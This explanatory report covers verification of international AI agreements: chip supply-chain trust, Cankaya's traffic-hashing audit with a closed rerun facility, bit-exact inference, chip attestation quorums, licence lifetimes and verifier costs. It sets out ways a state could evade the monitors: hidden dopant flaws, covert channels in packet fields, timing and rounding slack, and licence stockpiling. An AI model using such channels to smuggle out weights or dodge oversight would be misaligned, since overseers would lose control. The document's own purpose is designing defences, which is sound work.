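Cankaya doubts that inspection could ever show a complex chip to be free of planted flaws. Researchers have shown that a factory can plant a flaw by changing the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so the flaw is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.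 New AI hardware also takes years to develop, while Cankaya wants a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months.

Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful. Under their FlexHEG proposal, states could design the hardware together and justify every choice to one another, which would make it hard to slip in a deliberate weakness. Staff from each bloc would watch the factory, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Inspectors would also take detailed images of a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and compare them with the design. At that rate, they would have a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. The inspection would also fail if the flaw didn't show in the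 images, and altered dopants are meant to keep it from showing.

Petrie and Aarne argue more convincingly that states need to trust only the small processor beside the AI chip. It can be simpler and slower than the AI chip, and its designers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. But it is small only compared with the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, a task far beyond the simple circuits developed for nuclear arms control.

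Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed ways to check a chip from design through manufacture and found that none is sufficient alone. This supports Cankaya's caution, but Ilhan and colleagues instead recommend combining several methods, concentrating on the most critical chips, and giving neutral authorities a role in verification.

Aarne and Petrie also describe an option closer to Cankaya's, in which each bloc would supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. This might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, and either bloc could disable a device by making its own processor give wrong answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that three processors could settle disagreements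 by voting.

Cankaya would make the comparison in a guarded room instead of inside every device. That seems easier to start with, because it needs only a few special machines per site and works with chips already in use. FlexHEG's advantage is that it could block forbidden work before it happened, whereas Cankaya's system could only discover it afterwards.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in A's data centre. Cankaya's system would handle it as follows.

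1. The question and the reply pass through a network monitor on the fibre that connects the servers to the outside world. The monitor hashes all the traffic in groups of packets, without singling out this exchange.
2. The monitor sends the hashes to B. A receives an identical copy of the signal and recomputes every hash from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. A stores the traffic and keeps a manifest, which lists what each group of hashes contains.
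4. Later, B picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into a closed facility inside A's data centre.
5. A supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the matching manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
6. A's machine and B's machine each check the traffic against the hashes, run the model again, and look for violations, such as the use of an unapproved model.
7. The machines compare their verdicts. If these match, the facility releases a short message in an agreed format, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

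B never receives the question, the reply or the model. A cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones B has picked, because the hashes would no longer match.

If A cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the audit. If the rerun gives a different reply, A may have lied about the settings or the workload, or the equipment may be faulty. The states would need a dispute procedure to find out which.

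If the two machines disagree, nothing leaves the facility and an investigation begins. This protects A, because B's machine cannot send out anything that A's machine has not also produced. But it also lets A's machine block a finding that A broke the rules, so that B learns only that the machines disagreed. B could also abuse the rule by having its machine deliberately cause a fault to answer one yes-or-no question about A's data, so Cankaya wants an agreed limit on the number of faults.

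The closed facility has a precedent in nuclear arms control. CIVET, a system for checking warheads, analyses radiation data with jointly developed software on simple hardware and gives inspectors only a pass or fail result.

### Splitters, one-way links and small controllers

A's copy of the hashes comes from an optical splitter. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. It contains no electronics, and inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope or replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

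The link that carries B's choices into the facility has to be one-way, or B's machine could use it to send A's secrets out. Only the sending end has a laser, and only the receiving end has a light detector. A can also attach splitters to the link to watch for light travelling in the wrong direction.

Outgoing messages are harder to control because B's machine could hide data in the timing or wavelength of its light. A's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, which it sends on its own schedule. B might suspect A of changing the message, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to B's machine for comparison.

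Rerunning a large model takes a fast, complex processor, but B can trust only a simple one. Cankaya therefore divides the work between two devices. A small controller that B trusts keeps A's claimed result and passes only the inputs to an ordinary AI accelerator, which B does not have to trust. The accelerator returns its own result, and the controller compares the two. A compromised accelerator never receives A's result, so it cannot simply copy it. TrustGuard, an academic prototype with a similar division, needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code for its trusted part.

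Because A supplies the inputs, it could still hide the expected answer in them for a compromised accelerator to extract. B could make this harder by repeating some checks on a processor from another manufacturer.

### What the network monitor would do

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify the monitor in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The paper is a design and feasibility study, and they say the design still needs testing. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They note that other teams have built devices that do parts of the job at full speed.

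The monitor sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Hashing the traffic is not enough, because senders can freely fill in some packet fields. For example, a customer can send one hidden bit per connection by choosing between port 5000 and port 5001, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The monitor overwrites such fields with random numbers, which A and B generate together using a commit-then-reveal procedure like the one for a shared nonce. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that A cannot signal through their timing.

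Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second.

| Item | Estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| Hashes that B stores | 200 petabytes |
| Original traffic that A stores | 1,260 petabytes |
| Disks for A's traffic | About €22.5 million, under 1% of the data centre's cost |

These figures are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead, and that every packet gets its own hash. Hashing packets in groups and storing the text more efficiently could cut the totals by several orders of magnitude.

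Larger groups are also safer for A. If a hash covers one token in a predictable package, B can hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

### Why the rerun has to match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, then

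(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the size of the job. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of changing, 39% of 500-token replies would fail to match even though A had done nothing wrong. (The 0.1% is invented.)

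If B accepted near matches, A could hide messages in the permitted differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could send about 0.1 bits per token this way. For 200,000 chips at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest leak remaining in their design.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the variation is predictable. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards, if they used the same chip model, software versions, number format, division of work between chips, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes during normal operation, so A would have to record just one extra number each time it ran the AI model. The exception was some software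 for compressed models, which adds partial results in whatever order they finish, so A would have to avoid it.

B could do the rerun on different hardware. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA accelerators, including the A100 and H100, and tested it on a full pass through a small model. B could therefore check A's work without trusting an NVIDIA chip, although the program was not built for speed. The experiments covered only the use of trained models, and a treaty on AI development would also have to check training.

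A could instead run software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. An earlier version of such software reduced throughput by about 20%, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the version in its V4 model.

Exact repetition is also an obstacle to Cankaya's long-term alternative, zero-knowledge proofs. These would let A prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data, so B's machine would never handle A's secrets. But such proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet found an efficient way to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside one. They are also slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

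### What the site would have to allow

The design fails if A's servers have another way to communicate. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, the devices they touch, and the monitors' cables. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio signals and sound. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. The closed facility needs stricter protection, because B's machine handles A's models there and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the facility might fill only three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

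Researchers disagree about how feasible a shared facility is. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Harack and colleagues think that, with a serious effort, states could have a mutually verified data centre and special monitoring hardware in other data centres within a few years. Under Cankaya's version, the two sides would not need to trust the machines as much, though they would still need the same trust in the building.

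*If you can't trust then verify*, an essay that explains Cankaya's design, starts from the principle that adversaries can agree to physical inspection. This may be the weakest assumption politically, because A would have to accept foreign sensors and a foreign computer in the buildings that hold its most valuable models. A reader commenting on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, a copy of Cankaya's paper, argues that an early system needs only to raise a warning, which a rough classification of workloads could do. This would be less intrusive, but it would leave B with suspicions that B could not easily confirm.

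Cankaya and colleagues also leave undeclared data centres out of their design. At a declared site, the monitor is meant to stop A from taking out the results of hidden work, but A could still do the work and use the results inside. As an extra check, they suggest filling a machine's memory with random data and asking for random parts of it under a short deadline. A machine secretly using some of the memory would not have room for all the data, so it could not answer reliably in time.

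### Comparison with a quorum over chip attestations

| | Quorum over attestations | Equipment from each side |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The chipmaker's keys and the chip's protection of its own key | Optical parts and the security of the site |
| What a pass shows | The chip is genuine and runs known firmware | The sampled traffic came from the declared computation |
| Extra equipment | Little, because the chips already sign reports | Monitors on every outside link, storage and a closed facility |
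| B's presence on site | None for routine checks | Sensors, inspectors and a machine |
| Rule for a result | At least k of n verifiers accept | All machines agree |

A stolen NVIDIA signing key would not help A in Cankaya's audit, because the rerun has to reproduce the recorded traffic.

States could use both attestations and audits. Attestations would be an easy daily check on the chips in a register, and audits would cover the largest data centres, where a violation would matter most. If a data centre passed its attestations and failed an audit, B would have good reason to suspect the chips' keys or firmware.

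### Adding a third party's machine

Cankaya recommends at least three machines in the facility, with one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, which could be the neutral body N. A mismatch between two machines does not show which one is wrong, but if one of three disagrees with the other two, it is probably the faulty one. This assumes that those two do not share a fault, so the machines should come from different suppliers.

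N's machine would also help states that supply no equipment. C and D might worry that A and B had privately agreed to overlook each other's violations, and a third machine would make that harder to hide. But N would need hardware it could trust. Cankaya notes that securing a supply chain takes years and expensive infrastructure even for a national security agency. N would probably have to buy its chips from a company in one of the blocs. N's machine would also be another device handling A's secrets.

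If all three machines must approve a result, as Cankaya proposes, N's machine can also block it. The states could instead release any result that two of the three machines approved. A could then no longer suppress a finding alone, but B and N could together release a message that A's machine had rejected. Limiting each message to "pass" or "fail" would reduce the potential leak to one bit per check. At 3,000 checks a day, that is 375 bytes a day, a negligible part of a model but enough for several encryption keys. A would therefore probably insist that its own machine approve every release, and B would want the right to inspect the site if that machine blocked too many results.

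## Delay and running cost

Five verifiers can appraise a chip within seconds if their computers already have everything they need, but the appraisal can take weeks if a government first has to decide whether to accept the chip's new firmware. Nobody has timed or priced such a scheme between states. The times below come from laboratory tests and one commercial network, and the cost estimates are inferred from invented prices.

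### Waiting for computers and for governments

If all n verifiers receive the report at the same time, the relying party waits for the k-th acceptance. If the verifiers take times t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … ≤ tₙ to accept, the wait is tₖ. In a chain, each verifier starts when the one before it finishes, so the wait is t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ.

Suppose the five verifiers take 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 and 6 seconds, and all accept. If they run in parallel, the relying party has enough acceptances after 0.9 seconds if k is three, 1.5 seconds if it is four, and 6 seconds if it is five. A chain takes 9.4 seconds, plus the time to send the result back. If the verifier that takes 0.6 seconds rejects the chip, a relying party that needs three acceptances from parallel verifiers has to wait 1.5 seconds instead of 0.9.

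The effect of a few seconds' delay depends on when the check happens. A three-second check before each job adds 10% to a 30-second job and about 0.01% to a six-hour one. Checks at start-up are rarer, but a large training run cannot begin until its slowest chip has a verdict. If one verdict in 1,000 takes a minute, a run on 10,000 chips will almost certainly lose that minute, which wastes about 167 chip-hours. With a periodic licence, the delay has no noticeable effect as long as each chip renews before its old licence expires.

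The same formula applies to governments, with delays measured in days. Suppose the chipmaker releases firmware that fixes a security hole, and the five governments take 1, 2, 5, 15 and 40 days to review it before adding it to their reference values. Updated chips can pass after five days under a three-of-five rule and after 40 under unanimity. Until then, the operator has to either leave the hole open or install the update and lose recognition. The chipmaker could shorten the wait by showing the firmware to all five governments before release, but B's intelligence service would then learn about the hole while A's chips still had it.

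### Measured attestation times

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the complete attestation of an Intel processor's protected environment and one NVIDIA H200 chip took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs, with very little variation. The conditions were favourable because the verifier ran on the same machine as the chip, Intel's certificate data was already stored locally, and the verifier skipped some checks it did not yet support.

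*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports a much longer time for an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Attesting the platform through a service reached over an encrypted web connection took 8.3 seconds on average, also over 100 runs. Attesting the AI model took another 15.6 seconds. Reusing earlier reports would avoid much of this delay.

Attestation times can differ widely even for the same type of hardware. *Proof of Cloud: Data Center Execution Assurance for Confidential VMs* (2025) reports about 0.05 seconds to attest an Intel processor's protected environment on Google's cloud and 1.1 seconds on a locally run server, possibly because Google's machines reuse stored data. A treaty should therefore base its deadlines on tests in the data centres it covers.

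Producing the signature can take longer than checking it. *TPM-Attest* (2026) timed a desktop computer with a security chip over 50 runs. The first attestation took 15 seconds, mostly to read a log of about 8,000 entries. A repeat attestation took 2.98 seconds, of which signing took 2.1 and the network and server together took 0.7. If an AI chip signed at that speed, signing five reports with separate nonces would take 10.5 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for one report with a shared nonce.

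Delay can also make an attestation fail. Intel warns that the nonce may expire before the request finishes if NVIDIA's service responds slowly, and advises customers to build in retries. The short deadline that stops an operator from switching firmware would therefore have to allow for a slow network.

Frequent checks seem compatible with a commercial service. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a live network that rents out AI chips belonging to many independent owners and attests each machine again about every 72 minutes. If a machine fails, the system takes it offline and moves its work elsewhere. Several "validators" send out the nonces and collect the evidence, but they only pass it to a central service, which relies on Intel and NVIDIA to appraise it. The network is therefore better evidence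 of how often machines can attest than of how long independent verifiers would take.

### Signing by five verifiers or by thousands

Once the verifiers have reached their verdicts, signing adds little delay, even for very large groups. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes CoSi, a system in which many witnesses jointly sign one statement. The witnesses form a tree, and each combines the contributions of the witnesses below it and passes the result up.

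The experiment in the paper's 2016 version simulated up to 33,825 witnesses on no more than 32 physical machines, with a round trip of 200 milliseconds between any two witnesses. With 8,192 witnesses, a joint signature took slightly over two seconds on average and less than three in the slowest run. Signing might have been faster if the witnesses had run on separate machines, since hundreds of witnesses shared each processor.

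For small groups, collecting separate signatures was faster than CoSi and became impractical only beyond about 256 witnesses. A threshold scheme in the same experiment reached its limit at about 32, because all members had to exchange new secret shares for every signature. Five states therefore don't need CoSi's tree. CoSi's witnesses did far less checking than a government's verifier would.

Newer threshold schemes are much faster. Prototype software for threshold ML-DSA signs in 6 milliseconds with a trusted enclave as coordinator, but without one it takes 22 milliseconds for small groups and up to 194 milliseconds for 16 signers. These times are too short to include messages between continents. The version without an enclave needs five rounds of messages per attempt. If each round took 0.2 seconds and one attempt in four succeeded, a signature would take about four seconds on average.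 The verifiers could shorten this by making several attempts at once.

### How long a verdict should last

A relying party can save time by reusing an old verdict, but that verdict may be out of date. The table shows this trade-off for one million chips and five verifiers, if each chip renews its verdict when it expires. The middle column assumes that the chip enforces the expiry itself and that the verifiers withdraw approval at a random moment.

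| Verdict lasts | Average further use after approval ends | Appraisals per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 263 billion |
| 72 minutes | 36 minutes | 36.5 billion |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1.825 billion |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 261 million |
| 3 months | About 45 days | 20 million |

With a three-month licence, chips that renew a month early can keep running through an outage of several weeks. But if the verifiers withdraw approval the day after a renewal, the chips remain usable for almost three months. Petrie and Aarne see the same problem with firmware, because an operator could ignore a new rule until the licence ran out. Shorter licences reduce that delay but give operators more work. A treaty body could stop recognising a chip immediately, but that would not switch it off.

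Dalrymple suggests the other extreme, issuing new rules about every ten minutes. The same signed rules can go to every chip, and Dalrymple notes that a one-way broadcast could deliver them even to chips that cannot send anything out. Verdicts are harder to renew this often because each chip first has to send out its own evidence, which a one-way link into the data centre cannot carry. Either system would need to be available almost constantly. If chips stopped whenever they missed an update, an 11-minute outage could stop all of them. If they carried on under the old rules, an operator could avoid new ones by blocking the broadcast.

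A licence can also expire after a set amount of work, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. The sample licence in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about six days of continuous use at two billion cycles per second. In this simple design, the chip loses the rest of its allowance when it is switched off.

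The chip also has to record which licences it has used, and its tamper-resistant memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 spare bits would last just over three months with daily licences and 25 years with three-month licences. Petrie suggests larger allowances for this reason. Alternatively, the chip could request a new authorisation every time it starts, which needs no such memory but makes every restart depend on the verifiers.

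Owners might also stockpile licences to keep computing after the verifiers stop issuing them. A chip with four unused three-month licences could run for another year. Before issuing more, the verifiers could require signed evidence that the chip has used its earlier licences.

Checks at unpredictable times make a long validity period less risky. If A knows that a chip reports at noon each day, A can run forbidden firmware on it for six hours overnight undetected. If checks instead come at random, once a day on average, the chance that one happens during a six-hour violation is about 22%, or about 92% if the violation is on ten chips. This assumes that A cannot restore approved firmware before the deadline.

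### What five verifiers might cost

A simple model of the annual cost is

cost = N × a × n × c + n × F,

where N is the number of chips, a is the number of appraisals per chip per year, n is the number of verifiers, c is the computing cost of one appraisal, and F is each verifier's other costs. One million chips appraised daily by five verifiers need

1,000,000 × 365 × 5 = 1.825 billion appraisals a year.

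Each verifier handles only about 12 requests per second on average. Sending evidence from eight chips in each request, the maximum that Intel's service allows, would reduce the number to 125,000 a day per verifier.

The next table estimates the annual cost of one verifier. All the prices and staff numbers are invented. A key ceremony is a witnessed procedure in which officials create or replace signing keys.

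| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | One second on one processor core per appraisal, at $0.05 an hour | $5,000 |
| Operating staff | 25 people at $150,000 | $3.75 million |
| Secure sites | Two at $1 million | $2 million |
| Key ceremonies | Four at $50,000 | $0.2 million |
| Upkeep of reference values | Ten firmware reviewers at $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Disputes | 100 failures a day, one hour each, at $100 an hour | $3.65 million |
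| Total | | About $11.1 million |

Five verifiers would cost about $55.5 million a year, or $55.50 per chip. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, this comes to about 0.9% of its price. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support.

In this model, nearly all the money goes to people and buildings, and computing costs almost nothing. The cost per chip therefore depends heavily on fleet size. With only 10,000 chips, the five verifiers would still cost about $37 million a year, or more than $3,700 per chip.

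False alarms are the main reason to avoid very frequent checks. The table uses the same invented rate as before, with one appraisal in 10,000 failing for an innocent reason. If chips reported every 72 minutes, each verifier would face 2,000 failures a day and spend $73 million a year investigating them. An automatic retry could clear most of these failures, except those from chips that needed retries suspiciously often.

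The model leaves out slower chips, which could be the largest cost. Schambach and colleagues ran a small language model on an H200 with and without the chip's confidential-computing mode, and found a throughput overhead of 35–63%. If states required this mode for attestation and it reduced a chip's output by 35%, the loss would be worth about $2,100 per chip per year at the prices above, nearly 40 times the cost of the verifiers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* reports a difference of less than 3%, but at one request per second, which probably did not push the chip to its limit. The overhead in the first test came mainly from encrypting data moving between the processor and the AI chip, and it shrank as the chip handled more requests together, so large training runs may lose much less.

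Development would be a separate, mostly one-time cost. Petrie and Aarne outline a $10–100 million project to develop a working version of FlexHEG. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network monitor to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Verifier software for chips that already sign reports should cost closer to the network monitor demonstration than to FlexHEG.

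### Checking a random sample

The verifiers do not have to check every chip every day. If a fraction p of chips is faulty and the verifiers check m chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty chip is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 0.1% and m = 3,000, this is about 95%. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for their audits and find that 3,200 checks give 96%. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 3,000 checks work about as well for ten million chips as for one million.

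Sampling 3,000 of one million chips each day would reduce annual appraisals from 1.825 billion to about 5.5 million. The computing saved is worth very little, but innocent failures would fall from 100 a day to about one every three days, which would cut the cost of disputes from $3.65 million to about $11,000 per verifier. Sampling saves even more when checks are expensive. If a physical inspection cost $2,000, inspecting every chip once would cost $2 billion, while inspecting a sample of 3,000 would cost $6 million.

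The 95% figure depends on what the states consider a serious violation. A fault rate of 0.1% in a million chips means 1,000 bad chips, which may be too many. If only 100 were bad, one day's sample would have a 26% chance of including at least one, and reaching 95% would take ten days. The formula assumes that a check always recognises a bad chip. If checks missed half of the bad chips they examined, 3,000 checks would have a 78% chance of finding one when 1,000 were bad.

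All five verifiers must check the same sample, or few chips would get enough verdicts for a quorum. They can choose the sample with their shared random number after A has declared its chips, so that A cannot prepare only the chips that will be checked. Sampling is unsuitable if every chip needs its own licence to keep running, because the chips outside the sample would stop.

### Who pays, and who can afford a verifier

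The simplest arrangement to administer is for each state to pay for its own verifier and for A, B, C and D to split the cost of N equally. In the invented example, each would pay about $13.9 million a year, so a state with 1,000 chips would pay as much as one with 600,000.

A fee per chip would put more of the cost on the states with the most computing power. If A had 600,000 of the million chips, it would pay about $33 million of the $55.5 million. Fixing contributions in advance would therefore matter even more than it does for N's budget alone. The fee should apply to every registered chip whatever the verdict, because verifiers paid only for acceptances would have a reason to accept.

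A poorer state could easily afford the computers, but might struggle to hire firmware reviewers and keep a secure site running day and night. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people. Longer validity periods would help, because a verifier that renews three-month licences can close at night. The annual cost in the model would fall to about $2.4 million with eight operating staff, one site, reference values from N and only a sample of chips to check. However, by relying on N's reference values, the state would inherit any mistakes in them.

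Several states could also run one verifier together, and the chipmaker could do some of the routine work. Petrie suggests that regulators could decide who gets a licence while chipmakers distribute the approved licences from their existing servers. A state could hand over this delivery work and keep its vote, but the chipmaker could delay or block delivery.

A verifier may be unable to get the data it needs even if it can pay. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation, reference-value and certificate-status services would require a key from an NVIDIA account. According to Intel's documentation from June 2026, a key for its attestation service is still optional, but customers without one have no guarantee of availability and may face request limits. A government that NVIDIA could not legally serve might have to get the data through N. It could check NVIDIA's signatures on the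 reference values itself, but would depend on N to pass on new revocations promptly.
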